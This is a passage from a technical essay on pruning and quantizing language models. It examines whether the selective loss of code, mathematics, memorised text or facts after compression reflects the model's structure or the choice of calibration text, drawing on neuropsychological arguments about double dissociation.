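where I is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on that sample, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that is four times as active on code as on ordinary text scores about 4. The method deletes the 2 percent of neurons with the highest scores, measures the activations again and repeats.

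The main experiment used program code from GitHub as the sample to forget and data from the Pile, with most of the code filtered out, as the sample to keep. When OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code had fallen by 80 percent, its accuracy on general text had fallen by 20 percent. Accuracy here means how often the model predicted the next token correctly, not whether it could write working programs.

The selective loss in this experiment is expected, because the method selects neurons whose removal would produce it. Pochinkov and Schoots use the two samples to choose which ability is lost, an effect that a calibration set has by accident. They could also swap the samples, removing general ability and keeping code, so any double dissociation between code and prose is built into the method.

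Still, the method would fail on a network in which every neuron was as active on code as on prose. All the neurons would get the same score, so the method would do no better than deleting neurons at random. We can therefore learn something about a network from the largest gap the method can produce between the two losses. The next table gives that gap in percentage points for four models, depending on which neurons Pochinkov and Schoots removed.

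| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Pochinkov and Schoots tested every model on the same two kinds of text, so the differences between models are more informative than any single figure. The choice of text alone can't explain why feed-forward neurons in OPT separate code from prose better than those in Pythia do. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with dropout, and Pythia wasn't. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, because it should encourage a network to keep spare copies of what it has learned. Only one model lacked dropout, and the training data also differed, so their explanation is still a guess, though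 one worth testing.

Pochinkov and Schoots also found that Python was harder to separate from other program code than code was from general text. This would be expected if related skills share neurons, but also if the method only tracked how similar two texts look. Some of the loss must go beyond the most obvious surface features, because the selectivity became slightly stronger when they ignored the 50 most common tokens, many of them spaces and punctuation. They leave open whether the pruned models had lost the principles of programming or only the ability to handle text in that format.

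*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent and even more specific search, for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The researchers trained a classifier mainly on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. They then removed heads until the classifier gave the intended type of speech a probability above one half, and restored any that weren't needed to keep it there. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, compared with 10 for the best method guided by the transcripts alone.

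Such a search shows that removing a small set of heads can disrupt speech in a recognisable way. It's much weaker evidence that those heads perform a distinct language function, because the search stops as soon as it finds one combination that satisfies the classifier. The study's other results suggest that language functions are not neatly separated, since the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably and the effects of removing them depended on the kind of speech in the classifier's training data.

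### Memorised text, arithmetic and logic

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights without choosing a subject to remove. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Average curvature should be high for directions that many kinds of text share, and low for directions that matter only for a few particular passages, because most text doesn't use them.

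To estimate this for one table of weights, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and built two matrices. One, A, records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, G, does the same for the gradients at its outputs, which show how much each output affects the error. They then split the weight table into components, each pairing one direction from A with one from G. The curvature of a component is approximately

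λᵢ · μⱼ

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the strengths of the two directions in G and A. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest values until they made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public. The next table shows how much of each ability remained.

| Kind of task | Percentage of original score |
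|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

The loss in arithmetic could be narrow. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26 percent.

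This edit resembles ordinary pruning because A is, apart from a scaling factor, the matrix H that SparseGPT and GPTQ compute from their calibration text. A direction that the sample rarely uses gets a low value, so the edit is likely to remove it. Merullo and colleagues drew their sample from the mixtures used to train OLMo, and it was about 76 times the usual size, so it probably didn't miss whole subjects as a sample of 128 web pages can. But arithmetic would still count only in proportion to its share of the sample.

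They also tried deleting the weakest components of the weight tables, an edit that uses no text to rank the directions. It suppressed memorised passages about as well as the curvature edit. The model recited 99.9 percent of the passages exactly before editing, 3.0 percent after this edit, and 3.4 percent after the curvature edit. This is good evidence that the sample of text didn't cause the loss of memorised passages. The comparison doesn't cover the contrast between arithmetic and logic, where the influence of the text is harder to rule out.

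Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, so the figure for those passages needs further caution. They had no comparable target for facts, arithmetic or logic, so the differences among those are more informative. Scoring may still exaggerate these differences, because guessing earns half the marks on average in some logic tests, such as judging whether an expression is true or false.

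Merullo and colleagues' results on facts agree with those of Jin and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and different ways of choosing what to delete. In both, answers from memory got worse by more than answers from a source in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues also found that common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. This fits the idea that each rare fact depends on weights that matter for little other text. The pattern doesn't require a separate store for facts, because a method that ranks weights on a general sample would probably damage rare facts wherever they are stored in the model.

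The claim about arithmetic is less secure. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, how much pruning seemed to harm mathematical ability depended heavily on the calibration text. Repeating the curvature edit with a sample full of worked calculations would show whether the arithmetic loss here also depends on that choice. If arithmetic performance still fell by a third while logic performance held, the case for specialised arithmetic directions would be much stronger.

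A pruned model's apparent separation between mathematical and scientific reasoning may depend on the calibration text, which is why this kind of check matters. *Think Before You Prune* (2025), which studies calibration text that reasoning models generate for themselves, reports that calibrating on worked mathematics instead of general training text improved accuracy on hard mathematics tests by 7.1 to 8.4 percent but didn't help in other subjects. The pruned model did best on nearly every test when calibrated on the model's own reasoning. It then scored 35.1 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 10.7 more than with the mathematics text. If that difference is in percentage points, the model calibrated on mathematics did no better than guessing among four options, and calibrating on the model's own reasoning preserved some of the scientific ability that seemed lost.

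The pruning method also affects how much the calibration text matters. Another paper with the same main title, *Think Before You Prune* (2025), compares methods that remove whole components of reasoning models. Calibration on the task helped much more when the method ranked components by the gradient of the model's final error than when it ranked them using the mathematics behind SparseGPT. Two researchers who pruned the same model using the same general text could therefore disagree about how fragile its reasoning is, only because they ranked its components differently.

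## How to tell an effect of the procedure from the structure of the model

Xu and colleagues report results for LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned to 60 percent sparsity with SparseGPT, using different calibration data. Calibrated on C4, the model keeps 60.7 percent of its general ability and 14.5 percent of its mathematical ability. Calibrated on MetaMath, it keeps 46.2 percent and 52.2 percent, respectively. An engineer who saw only the C4 result would conclude that the model's mathematical ability is more fragile than its general ability, and one who saw only the MetaMath result would conclude the opposite.

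The loss of mathematics after calibration on C4 is evidence about this model compressed by this method with this text. It can't show that mathematics is the more fragile ability, because fragility here is a property of the original model, which was the same in both compressions. The loss still affects anyone who uses the model calibrated on C4.

The argument depends on a change of calibration text reversing which ability suffers more, and that doesn't always happen. Code trailed general ability by 60.3 points with C4 and 26.3 points with MetaMath. The choice of text accounts for a good part of the gap, but code suffered more in both cases, so it could still be the more fragile ability. Testing this would require calibrating on code.

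### Whether a reversal requires specialised weights

Calibration on mathematics can favour mathematics only if mathematics relies on some weights more than prose does. If mathematics and prose gave the same matrix H in every layer, up to a constant factor, changing the calibration text couldn't reverse which ability is lost more. Such a reversal is therefore evidence of some specialisation in the model.

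The reply is correct, but the specialisation may be very slight. In the earlier example with two weights, Wanda would still remove different weights for prose and code if their inputs differed much less. If the inputs are (1.1, 1) on prose and (1, 1.1) on code, calibrating on prose removes the second weight and calibrating on code removes the first. Either way, the error is 48 percent on the calibration text and 52 percent on the other.

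Scoring can turn even this small a difference into a large gap in test scores. Suppose a program has 200 tokens and any wrong token makes the program fail. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 99 percent of the time would write the program correctly about 13 percent of the time. At 98 percent per token, it would succeed less than 2 percent of the time.

The set of deleted experts gives more direct evidence of specialisation than test scores do. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, switching the calibration data to GSM8K changed this set far more than drawing a new general sample did. Guessing and question difficulty can't affect that comparison. It shows that the models use their experts differently for school mathematics, but not that any expert does only mathematics.

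### Double dissociations without separate parts

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied damage to a small artificial network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. The damage could produce a double dissociation, in which some versions of the network read concrete words better than abstract ones and others did the reverse. The network had no separate components, although many theorists would take such a pattern in patients as a sign of them. It had developed some specialisation, but this was not related to its structure in any obvious way.

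Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*) repeated the experiment with a simpler network, in which spelling units connect directly to meaning units and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damaging the connections among the meaning units harmed mainly concrete words, so the two sets of connections had partly specialised during training.

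Malharin and colleagues count a double dissociation if each deficit appears in at least one damaged copy. This standard is lenient, because a few of 100 randomly damaged networks may show the less common deficit by luck. Studies of a single patient have a similar weakness, a concern Plaut raised after comparing equally severe lesions in his network. The concern also applies to a model compressed only once, with one calibration sample.

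Chance can't explain the reversal in LLaMA-3.1-8B, because Xu and colleagues averaged results over eight samples of text from each source. Plaut's result instead weakens the next step in the argument, which infers from a repeatable reversal that the model has separate parts.

In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) describes how two tasks can dissociate even when both use the same two modules. If each task relies more on a different module, partial damage to either module mainly harms the task that relies on it more. In a language model, overlapping groups of weights could take the place of the modules. Calibrating on mathematics would then preserve more of the group that mathematics uses most.

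There may not even be groups. Davies repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which two patients have blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other has the opposite problem. This is a double dissociation, but it would be odd to call vision at 9 and 15 degrees separate abilities. Prose, word problems, formal mathematics and code might similarly lie on a continuum for a language model, with each test covering a small part of it.

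Separate parts can also exist without producing a double dissociation. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically don't reveal a system's modules. Not finding a double dissociation between two abilities is therefore weak evidence that they share the same weights.

Davies treats arguments from double dissociation as inferences to the best explanation, so their strength depends on the alternative explanations. For compressed models, the choice of calibration text is an unusually strong alternative, because calibrated methods aim to preserve whatever that text uses. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage removes some parts and leaves the rest working as before. Magnitude pruning and Wanda fit this assumption at the level of single weights, but SparseGPT and GPTQ also change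 the remaining weights, and an ability may fail because of those changes.

### What a crossed pattern does rule out

Some double dissociations, but not all, rule out the possibility that two compressed models differ only in how badly they are damaged. Davies, following Shallice, considers a single system that performs two tasks. Performance on the first task holds up under modest damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A modestly damaged patient therefore does better on the first task, and a severely damaged patient does better on the second. The two patients show a double dissociation even though their damage differs only in amount.

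To rule out the possibility that one model is simply less damaged overall, each must outperform the other on one of the tasks. The two versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B do so on the original tests, where the version calibrated on C4 scores higher on general ability and the version calibrated on MetaMath scores higher on mathematics. On the new tests, the MetaMath version scores higher on both, so it may simply be less damaged.

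Comparing two models on the same test also helps because the test is equally hard and equally easy to guess for both, and no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can change which model did better. Comparing general ability with mathematics inside one model uses different tests, so a difference in difficulty or ease of guessing, or a rescaling of either test, can change which score is higher.

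Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, showed that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, and returned to the problem in a 2003 *Cortex* editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* In the same issue, Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* explains that the test requires one pair of conditions in which performance on both tasks changes in the same direction, and another in which it changes in opposite directions. A single process can't produce both patterns if each score only rises or only falls as that process improves.

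In Xu and colleagues' results, whether general ability and mathematics improve together depends on which calibration sets are compared. Under SparseGPT on LLaMA-3.1-8B, replacing Wikipedia with the balanced mixture raises general ability from 56.4 to 59.7 percent and mathematics from 18.6 to 37.8 percent. Replacing C4 with MetaMath raises mathematics but lowers general ability. These models must therefore differ in at least two quantities, unless more of the same resource sometimes lowers a score.

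Those quantities don't have to correspond to a general module and a mathematical one. Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association is compatible with two processes that both tasks share. It can even occur when one process determines the other, for example if one must decline as the other improves. Pruning imposes such a trade-off. A fixed sparsity fixes the number of surviving weights, so keeping more of the weights that matter for mathematics means keeping fewer others. The opposite changes in the two abilities may partly come from that limit.

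Selective losses can still be useful evidence against specific theories. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater doubts that double dissociation can serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but points out that even a single dissociation can constrain theories if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. For compressed models, the reversal counts against any theory in which prose and mathematics use all the weights in the same proportions, though probably few people hold such a theory.

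### What each explanation predicts

The table compares two explanations for a selective loss. One is that the calibration text caused it. The other is that the ability is more fragile in the original model, regardless of which calibration text is used.

| Test | If the calibration text caused the loss | If the ability is more fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Change the calibration source | The loss shrinks, disappears or shifts to another ability | The same ability suffers most with every source |
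| Use a calibration-free method | The selective loss mostly disappears | The selective loss remains |
| Draw new samples from the same source | The loss recurs | The loss recurs |
| Add more text that exercises the ability | Retention rises with the share of such text | Retention hardly changes |
| Use new tests of the same ability | The loss recurs, and suitable text still reduces it | The loss recurs with every source |

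Testing with new calibration samples can't show whether the loss comes from the procedure or from the structure of the model, but it is needed to rule out chance. If the loss appears with only one or two samples out of ten, chance is enough to explain it.

A calibration-free method gives clear results only if the model keeps some of its abilities. Magnitude pruning left Qwen2.5-7B with 2.2 percent of its general ability, 0.8 percent of its mathematics and none of its code, which is too little to compare. LLaMA-3.1-70B is more informative because it kept 52.3 percent of its general ability after magnitude pruning, but only 15.4 percent of its mathematics and 14.5 percent of its code. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text, so this result supports the view that mathematics and code are more fragile, or at least that their tests are harder for a damaged model to pass. The uneven loss could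 also come from the rule of removing the smallest weights. Removing random weights instead, at a sparsity low enough for the model to keep some of its abilities, would help to check this.

In the graded mixtures, code and mathematics each survived better as their share of the calibration set grew, which suggests that the calibration text affects which abilities are lost. But this doesn't show that the abilities share weights. Even if mathematics had its own separate part of the network, more mathematical text would raise the scores of the weights in that part, and more of them would survive.

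The new code tests largely reuse the old problems, and code ability collapsed on them again with C4 as the calibration data. Mathematical ability held up better than general ability on the new tests, so much of its apparent fragility came from the choice of tests.

Many selective losses probably have both causes, because an ability can be both fragile and absent from the calibration text. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask how much of the loss depends on the text.

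### Splitting one loss

The gap between general and mathematical retention provides a simple example. For SparseGPT at 60 percent sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gap is

C4: 60.74 − 14.47 = 46.27

MetaMath: 46.20 − 52.16 = −5.96

The gap is 46.3 points under C4 and −5.9 points under MetaMath. The average of the two is 20.2 points, and each differs from it by 26.1, so more than half of the gap under C4 depends on the calibration source. Sampling noise hardly affects this result. Given the variation that Xu and colleagues report over eight draws, the standard error of the 26.1 is about 0.3 points, if the four scores vary independently.

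The 20.2-point average depends on which sources go into it, so it doesn't isolate the model's contribution. The next table shows this dependence for the same model and method.

| Sources compared | Gap with each source | Average gap | Part that depends on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 and Wikipedia | 46.3 and 37.7 | 42.0 | 4.3 |
| C4 and GSM8K | 46.3 and 1.8 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| C4 and MetaMath | 46.3 and −6.0 | 20.2 | 26.1 |
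| GSM8K and MetaMath | 1.8 and −6.0 | −2.1 | 3.9 |

No set of calibration sources is neutral, so the conclusion depends on which ones are compared. A researcher who compared only C4 with Wikipedia would conclude that mathematics is inherently fragile and that the text hardly matters, while one who compared only GSM8K with MetaMath would find no fragility. The balanced mixture gives a gap of 21.9 points, close to the average for C4 and MetaMath, but that figure also depends on which texts went into the mixture.

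The same calculation gives quite different results for other models, methods and tests. Every row below compares C4 with MetaMath at 60 percent sparsity.

| Model and method | Tests | Gap with C4 | Gap with MetaMath | Average gap | Part that depends on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | Original | 46.3 | −6.0 | 20.2 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda | Original | 29.4 | 17.4 | 23.4 | 6.0 |
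| LLaMA-3.1-70B, SparseGPT | Original | 37.7 | 1.7 | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | Original | 49.9 | −25.0 | 12.5 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | New | −11.0 | −26.9 | −18.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | New | −10.4 | −41.1 | −25.8 | 15.4 |

In all six rows, calibrating on C4 favours general ability over mathematics more than calibrating on MetaMath does. But the average gap between the two abilities changes direction with the tests. For both models with results on both sets of tests, it favours general ability on the original tests and mathematics on the new ones, so we can't use it to tell which ability is more fragile.

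The size of the source effect doesn't measure specialisation either. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the effect is more than four times as large under SparseGPT as under Wanda, with the same texts and tests. Both methods start from the same weights, so any specialisation in the model was the same before pruning.

### When code text doesn't save code

When LLaMA-3.1-8B is pruned with SparseGPT, the choice of calibration data can remove the gap between code and general ability. Calibrated on a mixture weighted towards code, the model kept 59.8 percent of its code ability and 58.1 percent of its general ability. If this were the only result, the model's poor code performance under C4 would seem to be simply an effect of the calibration text.

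Wanda gives a different result with the same mixture. The model kept 14.7 percent of its code ability and 39.0 percent of its general ability. Code text helped, since the model had kept only 1.3 percent of its code ability with C4, but most of the loss remained. The calibration source therefore doesn't explain all of the loss under Wanda.

Wanda's greater overall damage could explain part of this, because total retention was 37.1 percent under Wanda and 55.9 percent under SparseGPT. But code also trailed on LLaMA-3.1-70B, where Wanda did less damage. With the same kind of mixture, total retention there was 66.0 percent, with code at 51.4 percent and general ability at 73.8 percent. Code may depend on precise combinations of weights that stop working when Wanda removes some without adjusting the rest. If so, applying SparseGPT's adjustments to the weights that Wanda keeps should recover much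 of the lost ability.

### Correcting for guessing

Retention flatters any test that a model can partly pass by guessing. A better measure first subtracts the score expected from guessing:

corrected retention = (compressed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, using C4 as calibration data, lowered its mean commonsense accuracy from roughly 80.6 percent to about 68 percent, a retention of 84 percent. Random guessing would average about 37.5 percent on the two commonsense tests. Subtracting that from both scores lowers retention to about 71 percent, which is still far above the 0.4 percent for code, so guessing explains only a small part of the contrast.

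This model's commonsense retention of 20.4 percent after magnitude pruning is unreliable because it is below the level of guessing. If a scoring fault caused this, it might also have affected the model's other results, which is a reason to prefer the 70-billion-parameter model for the calibration-free comparison.

Guessing also affects broader claims about what compression destroys. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) report in *UNICOMP* that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning. When they removed half the weights of the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda, the model kept 84 percent of its knowledge score and 40 percent of its reasoning score. One of the three reasoning tests was GPQA Diamond, where accuracy fell from 33.3 to 23.3 percent. That counts as 70 percent retention, although 23.3 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Von Rad and colleagues attribute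 the apparent robustness to the multiple-choice format.

If GPQA Diamond counts as zero, reasoning retention falls from 40 to about 17 percent. The correction also lowers knowledge retention, for example from 66 to 43 percent on MMLU and from 86 to 80 percent on HellaSwag. Knowledge is still retained better than reasoning, although both appear more damaged than in the uncorrected figures.

Some of the contrast may still come from the calibration text. Von Rad and colleagues found that calibrating for reasoning raised pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50 percent of their previous level. Even if the full gain applied here, uncorrected reasoning retention would rise only to about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for knowledge. Mathematics would still look more fragile than multiple-choice knowledge, but by much less.

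### A crossed design

A crossed design needs at least one calibration source for each ability it tests, as well as a general source and a mixture. Two or more per ability would be better, because a single corpus can have peculiarities. GSM8K and MetaMath, for example, preserved quite different amounts of code ability. An experimenter who used only one of them could mistake a property of the corpus for a property of mathematical text.

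The experimenter should draw several samples of the same length from each source, filled with real text rather than padding, and can then compare the differences between sources with the differences between samples from the same source. Ali and colleagues' statistics are a good model. They repeated their main comparisons with separate calibration samples, compared the models question by question, and corrected for 111 comparisons to limit false positives.

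The compared models should also have similar overall damage. Otherwise, a calibration source may seem to protect an ability only because it causes less damage to everything. Pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda produced a well-matched pair. Total retention was 34.0 percent with C4 and 34.9 percent with MetaMath, but general ability was 6.5 points higher with C4 and mathematics was 5.5 points higher with MetaMath. These differences are smaller than under SparseGPT, but unequal damage can't easily explain them.

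Such matches will be rare, and the total depends on which tests it includes. A more general solution is to compress the model by several different amounts using each source of calibration data, then plot mathematical ability against general ability. If the sources differ only in how much damage they do, all the points should fall on one rising curve. In the Wanda results, the MetaMath model has lower general ability than the C4 model but higher mathematical ability, so the two models can't lie on the same rising curve.

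Each ability needs at least two tests, preferably in different formats, with scores corrected for guessing. Code tests should cover more than one programming language. Mathematics tests should include both written solutions and multiple-choice questions, since changing the tests reversed the average gap in the example above. The experiment should also include magnitude pruning or round-to-nearest quantization, random removal where the model still works afterwards, and at least two calibrated methods. Comparing SparseGPT with Wanda showed that the failure to protect code depended on the method.

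Five sources with eight samples each would require 80 runs for two calibrated methods at one level of compression. That is a lot, but not unreasonable, and Williams and Aletras carried out far more.

Other researchers can't interpret or repeat the results without a full description of the calibration set. The description should give the corpus and version, the number and length of the sequences, how they were filled, the random seeds, any overlap with the tests and any chat or question format. Jin and colleagues' description leaves out nearly all of this. Publishing the calibration sequences would be even better, and 128 passages make a small file.

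After deleting experts, an engineer can leave the router's weights on the remaining experts unchanged or scale them up to make up for the missing ones. Ali and colleagues found that scaling them up lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points on two models trained without such scaling. It also changed whether rerouting or replacing experts with constants worked better. Published methods often leave this choice implicit, so two teams could use the same calibration text, delete the same experts and still disagree about what the model had lost.
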